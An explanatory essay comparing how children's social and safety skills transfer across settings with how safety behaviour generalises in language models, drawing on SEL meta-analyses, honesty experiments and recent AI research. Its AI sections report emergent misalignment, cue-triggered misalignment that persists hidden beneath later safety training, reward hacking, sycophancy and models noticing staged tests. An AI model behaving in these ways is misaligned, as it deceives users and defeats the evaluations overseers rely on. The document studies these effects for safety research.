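*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments by Su and colleagues in which training data written in character spread misbehaviour further than data that were simply wrong. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that training a model to play a character usually changed little in what it internally represented as true, whereas emergent misalignment caused changes that extended well beyond the subject of the training.

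If bad traits spread this way, good ones might too, and OpenAI has trained a model on beneficial traits to explore this. But learning good behavior early may not protect a model much. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on stories of well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### How far from the training examples the effect reaches

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effects of harmful training are much more local than those of a change of character. A change of character should show everywhere, as a cruel person is likely to be cruel about both cooking and politics. The team found that harmful training affects a model's response to a prompt less the further that prompt is from the training examples, and that researchers can measure this distance before training starts.

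A language model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it passes the text through its layers. Li and colleagues ran the training prompts through the original model and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token. The average of these lists gave them a centre point for the training data. They did the same with each test prompt and measured how far its list pointed away from that centre:

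distance = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space with thousands of dimensions. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The team then trained the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and data. They collected answers to 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for evil. They sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, put them into groups of up to 20 and compared the groups' average scores. The rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that each more distant group had a lower score. In the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the training.

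These figures make the link look tighter than it would for single prompts, because averaging each group hides the variation within it. Li and colleagues also reported figures from the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers. For the three sets of bad advice, the training data tended to be closer to open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer. This was not the case for insecure code, but the pattern still held there.

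The format of the training examples mattered as much as the distance result suggests. The team rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Models trained on the code versions, which look less like the test questions, had misalignment rates 52.5% lower on average. The team also tested whether different kinds of harmful training produce one shared "misaligned" direction in the activations, as earlier work had proposed. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that model cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

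Li and colleagues also report exceptions. When they used the straight-line distance between the lists instead, the pattern reversed for Google's Gemma model trained on insecure code. Gemma's activations all point in nearly the same direction but differ greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length. Distance also failed to predict how the harm score changed when the researchers paraphrased a question or added random tokens to the end of it. These edits left the meaning almost the same but could still change the score a great deal, and the correlation between distance and the changes in score ranged only from −0.23 to +0.07. A direction fitted to the trained model's own scores predicted the changes in score better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but finding it requires training the model first.

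They also compared harmful training with instructing a model to be evil. Under instruction, the average correlation with distance was close to zero, which they take as evidence against a change of persona. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so the contrast is less clear than it seems.

This picture resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, with distance in activations as a rough advance measure of how much two tasks share. It predicts where a model will misbehave, but it doesn't explain why training a model to write flawed code would lead it to praise Nazis rather than just give flawed answers.

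A character that appears only in certain contexts could explain both sets of findings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisoned fish dishes and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were harmful, and they went beyond anything in the recipes. In another experiment, 90% of the training data was insecure code and 10% was ordinary helpful conversation. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when a prompt asked for the answer formatted as Python code.

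Dubiński's team also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the examples in which users asked for insecure code for teaching did misbehave when the test prompt mentioned an educational purpose. The request had confined the bad character to certain prompts without preventing it. The same could be true of good behaviour. A model that is honest in every conversation might have learned honesty as a feature of conversations.

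### Why safety may be harder to extend than competence

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that some of the difficulty lies in safety itself. For example, if a drone's target moves a metre, the direct path hardly changes. But if a forbidden block of airspace is in the way, the same metre may mean the drone has to fly round the other side of it. A learner who has seen the first target therefore has a good idea of the direct path to the second, but not necessarily of the safe path.

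The Lipschitz constant measures this as the largest ratio, across all pairs of tasks, of the difference in the right behaviour to the difference between the tasks. If a new task differs by 0.1 from one the learner has mastered, a constant of 2 means the right behaviour differs by at most 0.2, so copying the old solution will do little harm. With a constant of 20, the right behaviour could differ by as much as 2. Other things being equal, a learner needs more closely spaced examples when the constant is high.

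Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for a simple kind of machine whose condition changes step by step:

next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance

The matrix A describes how much of the present state persists, B the effect of the agent's actions, and D how outside disturbances enter. A further matrix, Q, sets how costly each departure from the desired state is, and this is the task. The matrix R sets the cost of acting. For each task there is a best rule for choosing actions. An "unsafe" agent uses the rule that earns the most on average, while a "safe" agent uses the one that does best when disturbances of limited total size do the most damage they can. The theorem compares how sharply the two rules change with the task:

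Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(unsafe)

The double bars mean the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. α lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if the direction of movement in which departures fade most slowly is also the one in which actions have the most effect and are penalized least.

The theorem has three conditions. The machine must be stable enough by itself, meaning that ‖A‖ is below a limit set by B and R. The matrices must be symmetric and give the same product when multiplied in either order, which splits the problem into separate one-dimensional ones. Finally, in a direction that determines α, departures must persist at least slightly and disturbances must have some effect. The theorem also assumes that the agent has learned the training tasks perfectly, so poor learning cannot explain the result.

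In the best case, α = 1. If ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are also 1, the first condition requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.26. When ‖A‖ is 0.1, the factor is 1 / (0.1 × 6), or about 1.7, so the safe rule must be at least 1.7 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. When ‖A‖ is 0.2, the factor is 0.83, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe rule is at least as sensitive as the unsafe one. A lower α weakens the result quickly because the formula cubes it. With ‖A‖ at 0.1, lowering α to 0.8 reduces the factor from about 1.7 to 0.85.

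The change between 0.1 and 0.2 comes from the proof, which sets a minimum for Lip(safe) and a maximum for Lip(unsafe). In this example the minimum stays at 1, while the maximum is 6 × ‖A‖, which is 0.6 when ‖A‖ is 0.1 and 1.2 when it is 0.2. The guarantee therefore holds only for machines that nearly settle by themselves, where an agent that ignores disturbances can behave much the same whatever the task. Slutzky and colleagues also estimated both constants numerically for randomly chosen machines. The safe rule's constant was consistently higher, even where the theorem gave no guarantee or its conditions failed.

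They then trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher and measured how far each agent's actions differed from its teacher's. These errors are comparable only within the same setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear machine, limited data | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Linear machine, limited data | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
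| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, had to fly to targets that were new to it. One safe teacher avoided forbidden cubes of space, and the other had learned to cope with the most damaging push at each moment. On the new targets, the agents that copied them made errors about six and eight times as large as those of the agent that copied the unsafe teacher.

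The customer-records experiment is closer to the work of an office assistant. The teacher, GPT-5.2, entered and edited records in a simulated web browser, with or without safety requirements in its instructions. These included telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. The student, a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, imitated the teacher about equally well in both conditions on tasks from its training. On new kinds of task, its error rose by about 9 points when the teacher had the safety requirements and by about 1 point when it did not.

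An error here is any difference from the teacher, so the figures don't measure how often the student did something dangerous. Slutzky and colleagues list the student's input as the task, the browser pages and its earlier commands, and don't mention the safety requirements. If the student never saw those requirements, it had to infer the rules from the teacher's actions, which may explain some of the extra error.

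The paper acknowledges that it studied only imitation, and that agents that learn by trial and reward might do better. The theory also covers only preparing for disturbances, not avoiding forbidden states, and it uses the Lipschitz constant as a proxy for how hard it is to generalise. A model with 1 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and a larger one may already have learned from general text how a careful clerk behaves.

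If good behaviour on trained tasks is weak evidence about new ones, developers have to test on new ones. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) calculate how many new tasks would be enough. They divide what a developer wants into many separate requirements, each with its own situations, measure of failure and limit on acceptable failure. A self-driving car might have one requirement for stop signs and another for sudden hazards, so that smooth driving on empty roads can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. The model is trained on some requirements and tested on others.

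Their simplest method estimates how much worse a model does on new requirements than on trained ones. It measures failures by the square of the amount by which they exceed the limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. To be within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw this many new requirements:

N = 8 × ln(4/δ) / ε²

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3,500 requirements, with ten examples of each. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of requirements. The calculation assumes that the developer can draw requirements at random from everything that matters. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a set that captures what people want.

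### What the explanations predict about the six conditions

None of these theories came from research on teaching, but each implies something about the conditions that seem to help people transfer a skill. The entries below are inferences from the theories, not empirical results.

| Condition | If models fall back on general text | If training shifts broad traits | If safe behaviour varies sharply with the task |
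|---|---|---|---|
| Practice resembles use | Matters wherever the default behaviour is bad | Matters less, since a trait should appear in unfamiliar settings | Matters a great deal |
| Varied examples | Each new kind of situation closes a gap | Help most if the examples share little except the trait | Help, but safety needs more of them than competence does |
| Teaching the reason | Helps if it changes what the model expects of an AI | Helps, because reasons reveal character | Helps if it makes the link between task and safe behaviour simpler |
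| Practice with feedback in the real setting | Closes the gap in that setting | Useful but not essential | Necessary for each new kind of task |
| Supportive surroundings | A prompt that reads like a story about a rogue AI makes misbehaviour more likely | Matter little if the trait is general, and a lot if cues switch it on | No clear prediction |
| Enough training | More examples of the same kind leave the gap open | The wider change may come only after the model has learned the narrow task | More training on the same tasks does not help |

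The sharpest disagreement is about how much the spread of a trait depends on new tasks resembling the training. If good traits spread freely, a developer could train a model on honest conversations and expect it to be honest when it handles a company's accounts. Slutzky and colleagues' argument implies that competence with the accounts would carry over better than care in handling them. Li and colleagues' results suggest an intermediate outcome, with honesty weakening gradually as the work becomes less like the conversations, though they measured only the spread of harmful behaviour.

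On the trait account, even varied examples can teach a model to make exceptions. In Dubiński's recipe experiment, the training data were varied, but fish always went with poison, so the model could learn a separate rule for fish. A developer could teach a similar split by taking all the examples of careful behaviour from conversations and rewarding only finishing the job in examples with tools. To prevent this, the training data must include safe behaviour in every kind of situation where the model could otherwise learn an exception.

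All three theories allow that explaining why an action is safe could help, but they differ on why it would, and an experiment could tell them apart. A developer could train two models on the same safe actions, include explanations for only one, and test both on tasks unlike the training. If the model given explanations behaved better on all the tasks, that would fit a change of character. If it behaved better only where the explanation specified what the new task required, that would fit Slutzky and colleagues' account better, since the explanation would be replacing many extra examples.

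The theories explain least about how long the effects of training last. Tice and colleagues found that adding good documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After further training, the models made the wrong choice 15.2% of the time with the late documents and 13.2% with documents throughout. That suggests timing can matter more than quantity. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models could look safe on the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the old coding tasks, so the later training had hidden the effects of the earlier training without removing them.

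## What hundreds of school trials and dozens of safety tests show when pooled

Few of the ideas about transfer have had a large test in schools, but hundreds of trials have compared pupils who took an SEL programme with pupils who did not. A meta-analysis combines such trials by averaging their effect sizes, and gives more weight to the more precise ones:

average effect = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights, where weight = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)

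Here v is the variance in a trial's result due to chance, which shrinks as the number of pupils grows, and τ² is the variance of the true effect from one trial to the next. When programmes differ a lot, τ² is large and a trial's size has little effect on its weight. If τ² is 0.06, a trial with 1,000 pupils in each group gets only about 1.3 times the weight of a trial with 100. The average therefore depends heavily on which small trials a reviewer finds and includes.

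### The main reviews of SEL

*The impact of enhancing students' social and emotional learning* (Durlak, Weissberg and colleagues, 2011) pooled 213 studies of universal programmes with 270,034 pupils aged 5 to 18. Just under half were randomised. The average effect size across all outcomes was 0.30. About half of the data came from pupils and the rest from parents, teachers, observers and school records. The table gives the results by outcome. A later review, *The Effect of Social–Emotional Learning Programs on Elementary and Middle School Students' Academic Achievement*, lists the same end-of-programme figures.

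| Outcome | What researchers counted | Effect at the end | Effect at least six months later (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional skills | Performance in interviews, role plays, questionnaires and other set tasks | 0.57 | 0.26 (8) |
| Attitudes | Pupils' reports about themselves, school and topics such as violence | 0.23 | 0.11 (16) |
| Positive social behaviour | Everyday behaviour, such as getting on with others | 0.24 | 0.17 (12) |
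| Conduct problems | Disruption, bullying, suspensions, delinquent acts | 0.22 | 0.14 (21) |
| Emotional distress | Anxiety, depression, stress, social withdrawal | 0.24 | 0.15 (11) |
| Academic performance | Grades and standardised test scores from school records | 0.27 | 0.32 (8) |

The effect on skills in set tasks was more than twice the effect on everyday behaviour. A role play at the end of a course is closer to the lessons than a quarrel in the lunch queue is, so we would expect this drop if part of the skill fails to carry over. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two averages come from different sets of studies. Just 32% of the studies measured skills at all, so most could not show whether pupils had learned what the programme taught. Only 33 studies followed pupils for six months or more, and the table does not show how far their effects had faded, because its last two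 columns also come from different sets of studies.

Six years later Taylor, Oberle and colleagues (2017), in *Promoting Positive Youth Development Through School-Based Social and Emotional Learning Interventions*, reviewed only follow-up studies. They found 82 programmes, 38 of them outside the United States, with 97,406 pupils measured between 6 months and 18 years after the lessons ended. They report that the taught pupils were still ahead in skills, attitudes and well-being. Blad (2017), in *College & Workforce Readiness Report Roundup*, adds that in the eight studies with academic results the taught pupils were about 13 percentile points ahead, an effect size of about 0.33. That is a large effect for a few lessons on feelings, and eight studies out of 82 are weak evidence for it, since researchers who manage to collect school grades years later may differ from those who don't.

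The largest review is *The state of evidence for social and emotional learning* (2023), by a mostly Yale-based team led by the psychologist Christina Cipriano. It covers 424 studies from 2008 to 2020, with 252 programmes and 575,361 pupils in 53 countries. *Understanding the Use of Social and Emotional Learning in Elementary Schools* gives its overall effect as 0.19 at the end of a programme and 0.17 later. Knowt's *Universal School-Based SEL Meta-Analysis (2008-2020)* lists effects of 0.29 for school climate and safety, 0.22 for skills and 0.18 for helpful behaviour, but it is an anonymous set of study notes and so a weak source. If those figures are right, the gap between the effects on skills and on everyday behaviour nearly closed after 2008, mainly because the effect on skills was much smaller than in the older studies.

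Keenan, Mallion and colleagues (2026) did a stricter review, *Universal Social and Emotional Learning Toolkit technical report*, for the Youth Endowment Fund, an English charity that works to prevent youth violence. They included only studies that compared a manual-based programme with usual practice and aimed to reduce violence, crime or related behaviour. The 56 studies, 55 of which the report classifies as randomised trials, covered about 64,430 pupils and 630 outcomes. The average benefit was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29). Behavioural difficulties improved by 0.21, handling emotions by 0.14 and relationships by 0.12. The gain in helping others, 0.08, was not statistically significant.

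Two large reviews with different rules have both found an average effect of about 0.2, so the figure is unlikely to be a product of one team's choices. But few programmes have effects close to that average. Keenan and colleagues estimate τ² at 0.06, which means that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.24 around the average of 0.21. If they follow a bell curve, roughly one in five is zero or harmful. The evidence for an effect of 0.18 on violence is weaker than their report's "very high" confidence rating suggests, because the p-value rose from 0.041 to 0.056 when the team allowed for several outcomes coming from the same study.

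### Who saw the change, and where

Teachers' ratings made up 41% of the 630 outcomes in Keenan and colleagues' review, and pupils' own reports made up 33%. Another 11% came from tests or answers to hypothetical scenarios, 7% from observation, 7% from parents, and about 1% each from school records and classmates. Teachers delivered the programme in 49 of the 56 studies, so the teachers who rated pupils had often spent months teaching the programme themselves or worked with someone who had.

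Such a teacher may notice self-control she would have missed before, or hope to find it. The reviews offer only weak evidence on how much this matters. Durlak and colleagues found that, for positive social behaviour, other people's ratings produced larger effects than pupils' own. But this was one of four significant results in 72 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. Keenan and colleagues found teachers' ratings only 0.04 standard deviations more favourable than school records, and parents' ratings 0.41 more favourable. The school records covered eight outcomes in all, and the estimates have roughly one degree of freedom, meaning they draw on almost no independent information.

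Even unbiased teacher ratings would leave open whether the skills carry over to new situations. Teachers see pupils in the building where they had the lessons, among the same classmates, with the adult who praises the taught behaviour close by. On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, the place, the social setting and often the purpose have barely changed. Stokes and Baer's warning applies here, since a pupil may have learned exactly where sharing gets praised. An effect of 0.2 on teachers' ratings is decent evidence of near transfer, from the SEL lesson to the rest of the school day, but little evidence of transfer outside school.

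Two results in the 2023 review bear more directly on that question. According to KQED's *Is Social-Emotional Learning Effective?*, three of the review's 12 kinds of outcome did not improve, including family relationships and disciplinary incidents. Family relationships are the outcome furthest from the classroom. Disciplinary incidents are recorded events, so a rater's optimism affects them less, but it is odd that they did not improve when ratings of behaviour did. Neither result proves that skills fail to carry over outside school, because suspensions depend on a head teacher's policy as well as on the pupil, and an eight-year-old has limited power to improve family relationships.

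When pupils rate their own skills, the results can miss a real gain as easily as show a false one. *A matter of skills* (van de Sande, 2024) tested a version of the Dutch programme Skills4Life that its developers had adapted for teenagers who spend part of the week in work placements, and found no effect on any of the five skills taught. Pupils may have overrated themselves at the start, then marked themselves more harshly once the lessons had taught them what the skills involve. Some may also have read the questions differently. The item "When I'm in a fight, I say what I think" counts speaking up as a skill, but pupils whose families value putting others at ease may not see it as one. Van de Sande also reviewed 40 evaluations of programmes for adolescents and found that only five had measured every skill the programme taught.

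### Reach across groups of pupils

Many American reviewers ask instead whether the results hold for all groups of pupils. *To Whom Do These Results Apply?* (2025), in the *Review of Educational Research*, examined 158 articles on 97 trials for evidence that SEL programmes work for students of colour. A school needs to know this before it spends money on a programme tested on different groups of children.

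Keenan and colleagues' figures are mildly reassuring on this point. The average benefit was 0.25 in studies where at least half of the pupils were Black or from other "Global Majority" groups, 0.16 in studies with some diversity and 0.15 where more than 85% of pupils were white. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). The figures compare whole samples, so they can't show which pupils within a mixed class benefited. Also, 17 of the 56 studies did not report ethnicity.

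Results like these can't settle whether skills transfer, because each new trial repeats much the same measurement in a new school. Researchers learned a great deal about reach from the 53 countries in the 2023 review, but very little about transfer.

### What the more effective programmes had in common

Reviewers have looked for programme features associated with larger effects, and the four best known form the acronym SAFE. A sequenced programme builds a skill in connected steps. An active one has pupils practise, for example in role plays. A focused one sets aside time mainly for personal or social skills, and an explicit one names the skills it aims to teach.

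In Durlak and colleagues' review, the 176 programmes with all four SAFE features produced significant gains on all six outcomes. The other 37 did so on three: attitudes, conduct problems and academic performance. Counting significant results exaggerates the contrast, because averages from 37 programmes are less precise than averages from 176, so they will miss more real effects. But the variation in effects on skills is also evidence of a difference. About 65% of it was beyond what chance would explain before the team split the studies by SAFE, and less than 15% was afterwards.

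Later reviews only partly agree. According to Keenan and colleagues, the 2023 review found larger gains in skills and larger falls in aggressive or disruptive behaviour where programmes followed SAFE closely. Taylor and colleagues found no difference at follow-up, but nearly all of their programmes had all four SAFE features, which left few others for comparison.

Even a consistent difference would be weak evidence that the SAFE features caused it, because developers were not randomly assigned to write sequenced or unsequenced courses. A team that plans its lessons step by step may also train teachers better, choose keener schools and run a better study. The "explicit" feature can also affect how skills are measured. When a programme names its target skills, researchers can easily write a test of exactly those skills, and the effect on that test will be large whether or not pupils behave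 differently in the playground. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary one feature of a single programme and randomly assign classes to the versions.

Durlak's team ran into this difficulty with their own predictions. They expected programmes that added work with parents or changes across the whole school to do better than lessons alone, as the idea of supportive surroundings also implies, but these larger programmes did no better. However, only 65% of them had all four SAFE features, compared with 90% of teacher-led courses, and 31% reported problems in delivery, compared with 22%. Poorer teaching may have cancelled the benefit of the extra components. The advocacy body CASEL, by contrast, lists a multicomponent approach among the features of the most effective programmes in the 2023 review.

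Longer training does no better in such comparisons. In Durlak's review, longer programmes had somewhat smaller effects on skills, with a correlation of −0.25. Keenan and colleagues found an advantage for courses of one to three months, but this was the only significant result among 21 programme features, and together the features did not explain why effects differed. *What we Know, and What we Need to Find out*, a review of the meta-analyses, concludes that there is little consistent evidence about when SEL works best. The SAFE ratings are also a crude test of the six conditions. Coders rated a programme "active" if it included any role play, however little it resembled a real quarrel, and SAFE does not record whether teachers explained the reason for a rule.

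### Disputes over the averages

Max Eden of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Congress that advocates had "oversold" the research. According to KQED, he objects that many studies in the large reviews do not meet the standards of outside bodies such as the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse. He also objects to the measures, arguing that pupils taught to give certain responses to certain phrases will give them more often than untaught pupils, and that this may show nothing about what they feel. Researchers who write their own questionnaires are more likely to find that a programme succeeded.

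Critics also question the reviewers' independence. Cipriano directs a Yale centre whose stated mission is to advance SEL, and Weissberg and Taylor, who co-wrote the 2011 and 2017 reviews, have worked for CASEL. In 9 of the 56 studies that Keenan and colleagues pooled, the researchers had a financial interest in the programme.

Cipriano replies that her team tried to collect every study, including unpublished ones with negative results, and that anyone can examine the data. Checks for missing studies mostly support the reviewers. Durlak and colleagues used a method called trim and fill, which estimates how many unflattering results are missing from a lopsided set and adds them back. Most averages hardly changed, except the effect on skills in SAFE programmes, which fell from 0.69 to 0.45. Keenan and colleagues used the same method and found no missing studies, though one of their two tests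 for lopsidedness was positive.

Study quality is a harder concern to dismiss. Keenan and colleagues rated 14 of their 56 studies high in quality, 32 moderate and 10 low. They rated the 2011 and 2017 meta-analyses themselves low and the 2023 one moderate. *Promoting Holistic Student Development Through Universal School-Based Social-Emotional Learning in China* illustrates how weaker designs can inflate results. Its 52 Chinese studies gave an average effect of 0.56, almost three times the recent international figure, and the review attributes part of this to small, non-randomised studies led by researchers.

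Defenders can answer Eden well with academic results, because a maths test contains no SEL phrases to repeat. Durlak and colleagues accepted only grades and standardised scores from school records and found an effect size of 0.27, equal to 11 percentile points. Ha, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Cipriano, pooled 40 studies from 2008 to 2020 covering 33,737 pupils. The Hechinger Report describes the gain they found as real but much smaller than 11 points. Education Next's *Do Universal SEL Programs Raise Test Scores?* questions how much the average means, because it combines 25 American studies with single studies from countries as different as Finland and Tanzania. Teaching to the test therefore doesn't explain the academic gain, though the newer estimate is smaller. A pupil who concentrates better in maths has carried something from one lesson to another, but that is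 a side benefit of programmes meant to improve conduct, which marks reflect only indirectly.

### Whether a child behaves alike in different places

The lack of measurements outside school would matter less if children who behave well at school also behaved well everywhere else. One way to check is to compare ratings by parents and teachers. Achenbach, McConaughy and Howell (1987), in *Child/Adolescent Behavioral and Emotional Problems*, pooled 119 studies in which two people had rated the same child. Raters in the same role, such as a mother and a father, agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.60, but raters in different roles, such as a parent and a teacher, agreed much less, with an average of 0.28.

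A correlation of 0.28 means that one rating accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement is error, since even two parents who live with the same child don't agree perfectly. If 0.60 is the highest correlation two raters can reach when they see a child in the same setting, dividing 0.28 by 0.60 gives a rough estimate of about 0.47 for the true correlation between behaviour at home and at school, which is moderate. A child who improves at school may well improve at home, but a teacher's rating can't replace assessing the child's behaviour at home.

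Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had approached the problem more directly in the 1920s by giving children chances to cheat. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928) they tested nearly 11,000 American pupils aged 8 to 16. In one method, pupils took a test, the researchers secretly copied the papers, and the pupils then marked their own work with an answer key. The researchers could then check the marked papers against the copies for altered answers. In another, pupils had to mark small circles with their eyes shut, which was so hard that a high score meant they had peeked. Other tests gave them chances to keep coins from a puzzle box, exaggerate their athletic results or cheat in party games.

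Children behaved fairly consistently when given two chances to cheat in the same way in the same classroom, but the average correlation across different kinds of test was only about 0.23. Many children who altered their answers did not take the coins. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is largely a set of separate habits, each tied to particular situations, and that conduct carries over to the extent that situations share features. Thorndike, who taught at the same college in New York, held a very similar view.

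Roger Burton disputed this in *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963). He kept only the more reliable tests and looked for a single dimension along which the children differed. It accounted for 35% to 43% of the variation, which he took as evidence of a modest general tendency to be honest. Epstein and O'Brien (1985), in *The Person-Situation Debate in Historical and Current Perspective*, argued that a single test is simply a poor measure of a child, as a single question is a poor exam. The usual formula for combining tests shows how much this can matter:

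correlation between two sets of k tests = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.23 and nine tests in each set, the result is 0.73. Children's average honesty over many situations is therefore fairly predictable, even though their honesty in any one of them is not. Both sides can accept these numbers, and both matter to a school. A programme that makes pupils slightly more honest on average has had a real effect. But a parent who wants to know whether a daughter will return a lost wallet learns little from her conduct in one exam.

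### Whether a model that passes one safety test passes others

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked a similar question about language models. Before a set of training experiments, they collected the scores of 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The tests cover topics including deception, harmful requests, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (cheating to get a good score without doing the task).

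For each pair of tests, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's rank on one test and its rank on the other. The 33 tests make 528 pairs, and the average correlation ρ was 0.107. If two tests were uncorrelated, a model's ranks on them would typically differ by about 5.3 places out of 13. At a correlation of 0.107, they differ by about 5.0 places, only slightly less.

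The link is weak, but it is larger than shuffling the scores would produce. Jagadeesh and colleagues shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, and 95% of the resulting averages lay between −0.019 and 0.029. This check is necessary because, with so few models, any two unrelated tests would have a correlation beyond 0.5 in either direction about one time in twelve by chance.

The team also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differ most. This first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data. With 13 models there can be at most 12 components, so an even split would give each about 8%, but the first is always the largest and takes more than that even in shuffled data. Most of the variation between models still falls outside the first component. The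 28.2% is hard to compare with Burton's 35% to 43%, because the share depends on how many tests and how many children or models are included.

Some tests of the same behaviour agreed strongly, including two of sycophancy and two of whether a model admits that it lacks the information to answer, but two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not. The correlations are lower than would be expected if training shifted one broad character, but unlike tests still correlate, which would not be expected if training formed only habits specific to each situation. Hartshorne and May's results also fell between these two predictions.

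More capable models might also do better on all the tests because they know more or follow instructions better. To control for this, Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each score that they could predict from results in science, mathematics and programming. The average correlation fell to 0.063, still outside the shuffled range, and the first component stayed at about 28%. They then predicted the models' ranks on each test from the first component of all the others. Those predictions correlated with the real ranks at 0.288 on average, or 0.165 with capability removed. As with honesty in children, many tests together predicted better than one test alone.

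Models and children are too different for a comparison of 0.107 and 0.23 to show which are more consistent. Hartshorne and May's pupils came from thousands of families. The 13 models all came from OpenAI, which reuses data and methods from one release to the next, but the shuffling treats them as unrelated. If OpenAI worked on both deception and sycophancy before each release, newer models would outrank older ones on both, even if the two behaviours were unrelated inside any model. A school that added one lesson on honesty and one on kindness every year would see the same pattern across its year groups. Jagadeesh and colleagues limit their conclusion to this set of models.

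Measurement error also differs between tests of children and tests of models. A child can see the puzzle box for the first time only once, so luck and mood affect the result. A developer can run a model on the same scenario thousands of times and measure its rate of misbehaviour precisely, which makes it harder to blame low correlations between models on noisy scores.

Correlations across models can also miss how each model's behaviour changes between situations. Suppose every model were honest in 99% of conversations and 60% of tasks with tools, with only random differences between models. The correlation would be near zero, even though every model became less honest by about the same amount when using tools. A developer who wants to know whether a model that is honest in chat stays honest when handling email has to test it in both. To find out whether improving one behaviour would improve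 another, the developer has to train the first and measure the second, because two scores can rise together without either affecting the other.

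## Tests that the child or the model does not know are tests

A pupil who fills in a questionnaire about kindness knows that adults hope for kind answers. A child in a role play knows that the teacher is watching, and a language model may notice signs that a prompt is staged. Researchers in both fields have tried to conceal their tests, as Hartshorne and May did when they gave children chances to cheat without telling them that their honesty was being tested. Concealing the test has made a large difference to the results for children's safety skills, but hardly any in one large study of arithmetic.

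### What children do when they find a gun

Researchers can test a gun-safety lesson by asking a child to say the rule, watching the child act it out in a role play, or arranging for the child to find a disabled gun with no adult in sight. In this last test, called an in-situ assessment, the child doesn't know that anyone is watching.

*An evaluation of two procedures for training skills to prevent gun play* (2004) used all three tests with 31 American children aged four and five, each randomly assigned to one of two courses or to none. One course was the National Rifle Association's Eddie Eagle, which teaches children four steps to take if they find a gun. Its main element today is an eight-minute cartoon, according to *Stop, don't touch, run away!* (2025), a paper on youth programmes funded by the firearm industry. The other course was behavioural skills training, in which a trainer explains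 and demonstrates the steps, has the child rehearse them and corrects mistakes.

Children from both courses learned to say the safety message, but only those who had rehearsed could carry out the steps in a supervised role play. Neither group used the skills when they came across a gun outside the training session, so the role play alone would have made the rehearsal course look successful.

In an earlier randomised trial, *Teaching firearm safety to children*, 53% of pairs of children played with the gun, and those who had taken the course behaved no differently from those who had not. Parents were poor at predicting their own children's interest in guns.

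Some researchers then added training at the place where the child failed. In *Teaching safety skills to children to prevent gun play*, Himle and colleagues (2004) taught eight preschoolers that if they found a gun, they should stop, not touch it, leave and tell an adult. After ordinary rehearsal, three did this when they found a gun during free play. The other five needed in-situ training, in which the trainer steps in after a mistake and has the child practise the correct steps on the spot.

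*Evaluating behavioral skills training with and without simulated in situ training* (Miltenberger, Gross and colleagues, 2009) compared three groups of children. One group had behavioural skills training, one had the same training plus a simulated version of in-situ training, and one had neither. When the children found a gun, the trained groups did no better than the untrained one. The researchers then gave real in-situ training to every child who had failed, including those in the untrained group, and scores rose significantly in all three groups. In a last test, another child challenged each participant to play with the gun, and a high percentage still used the skills.

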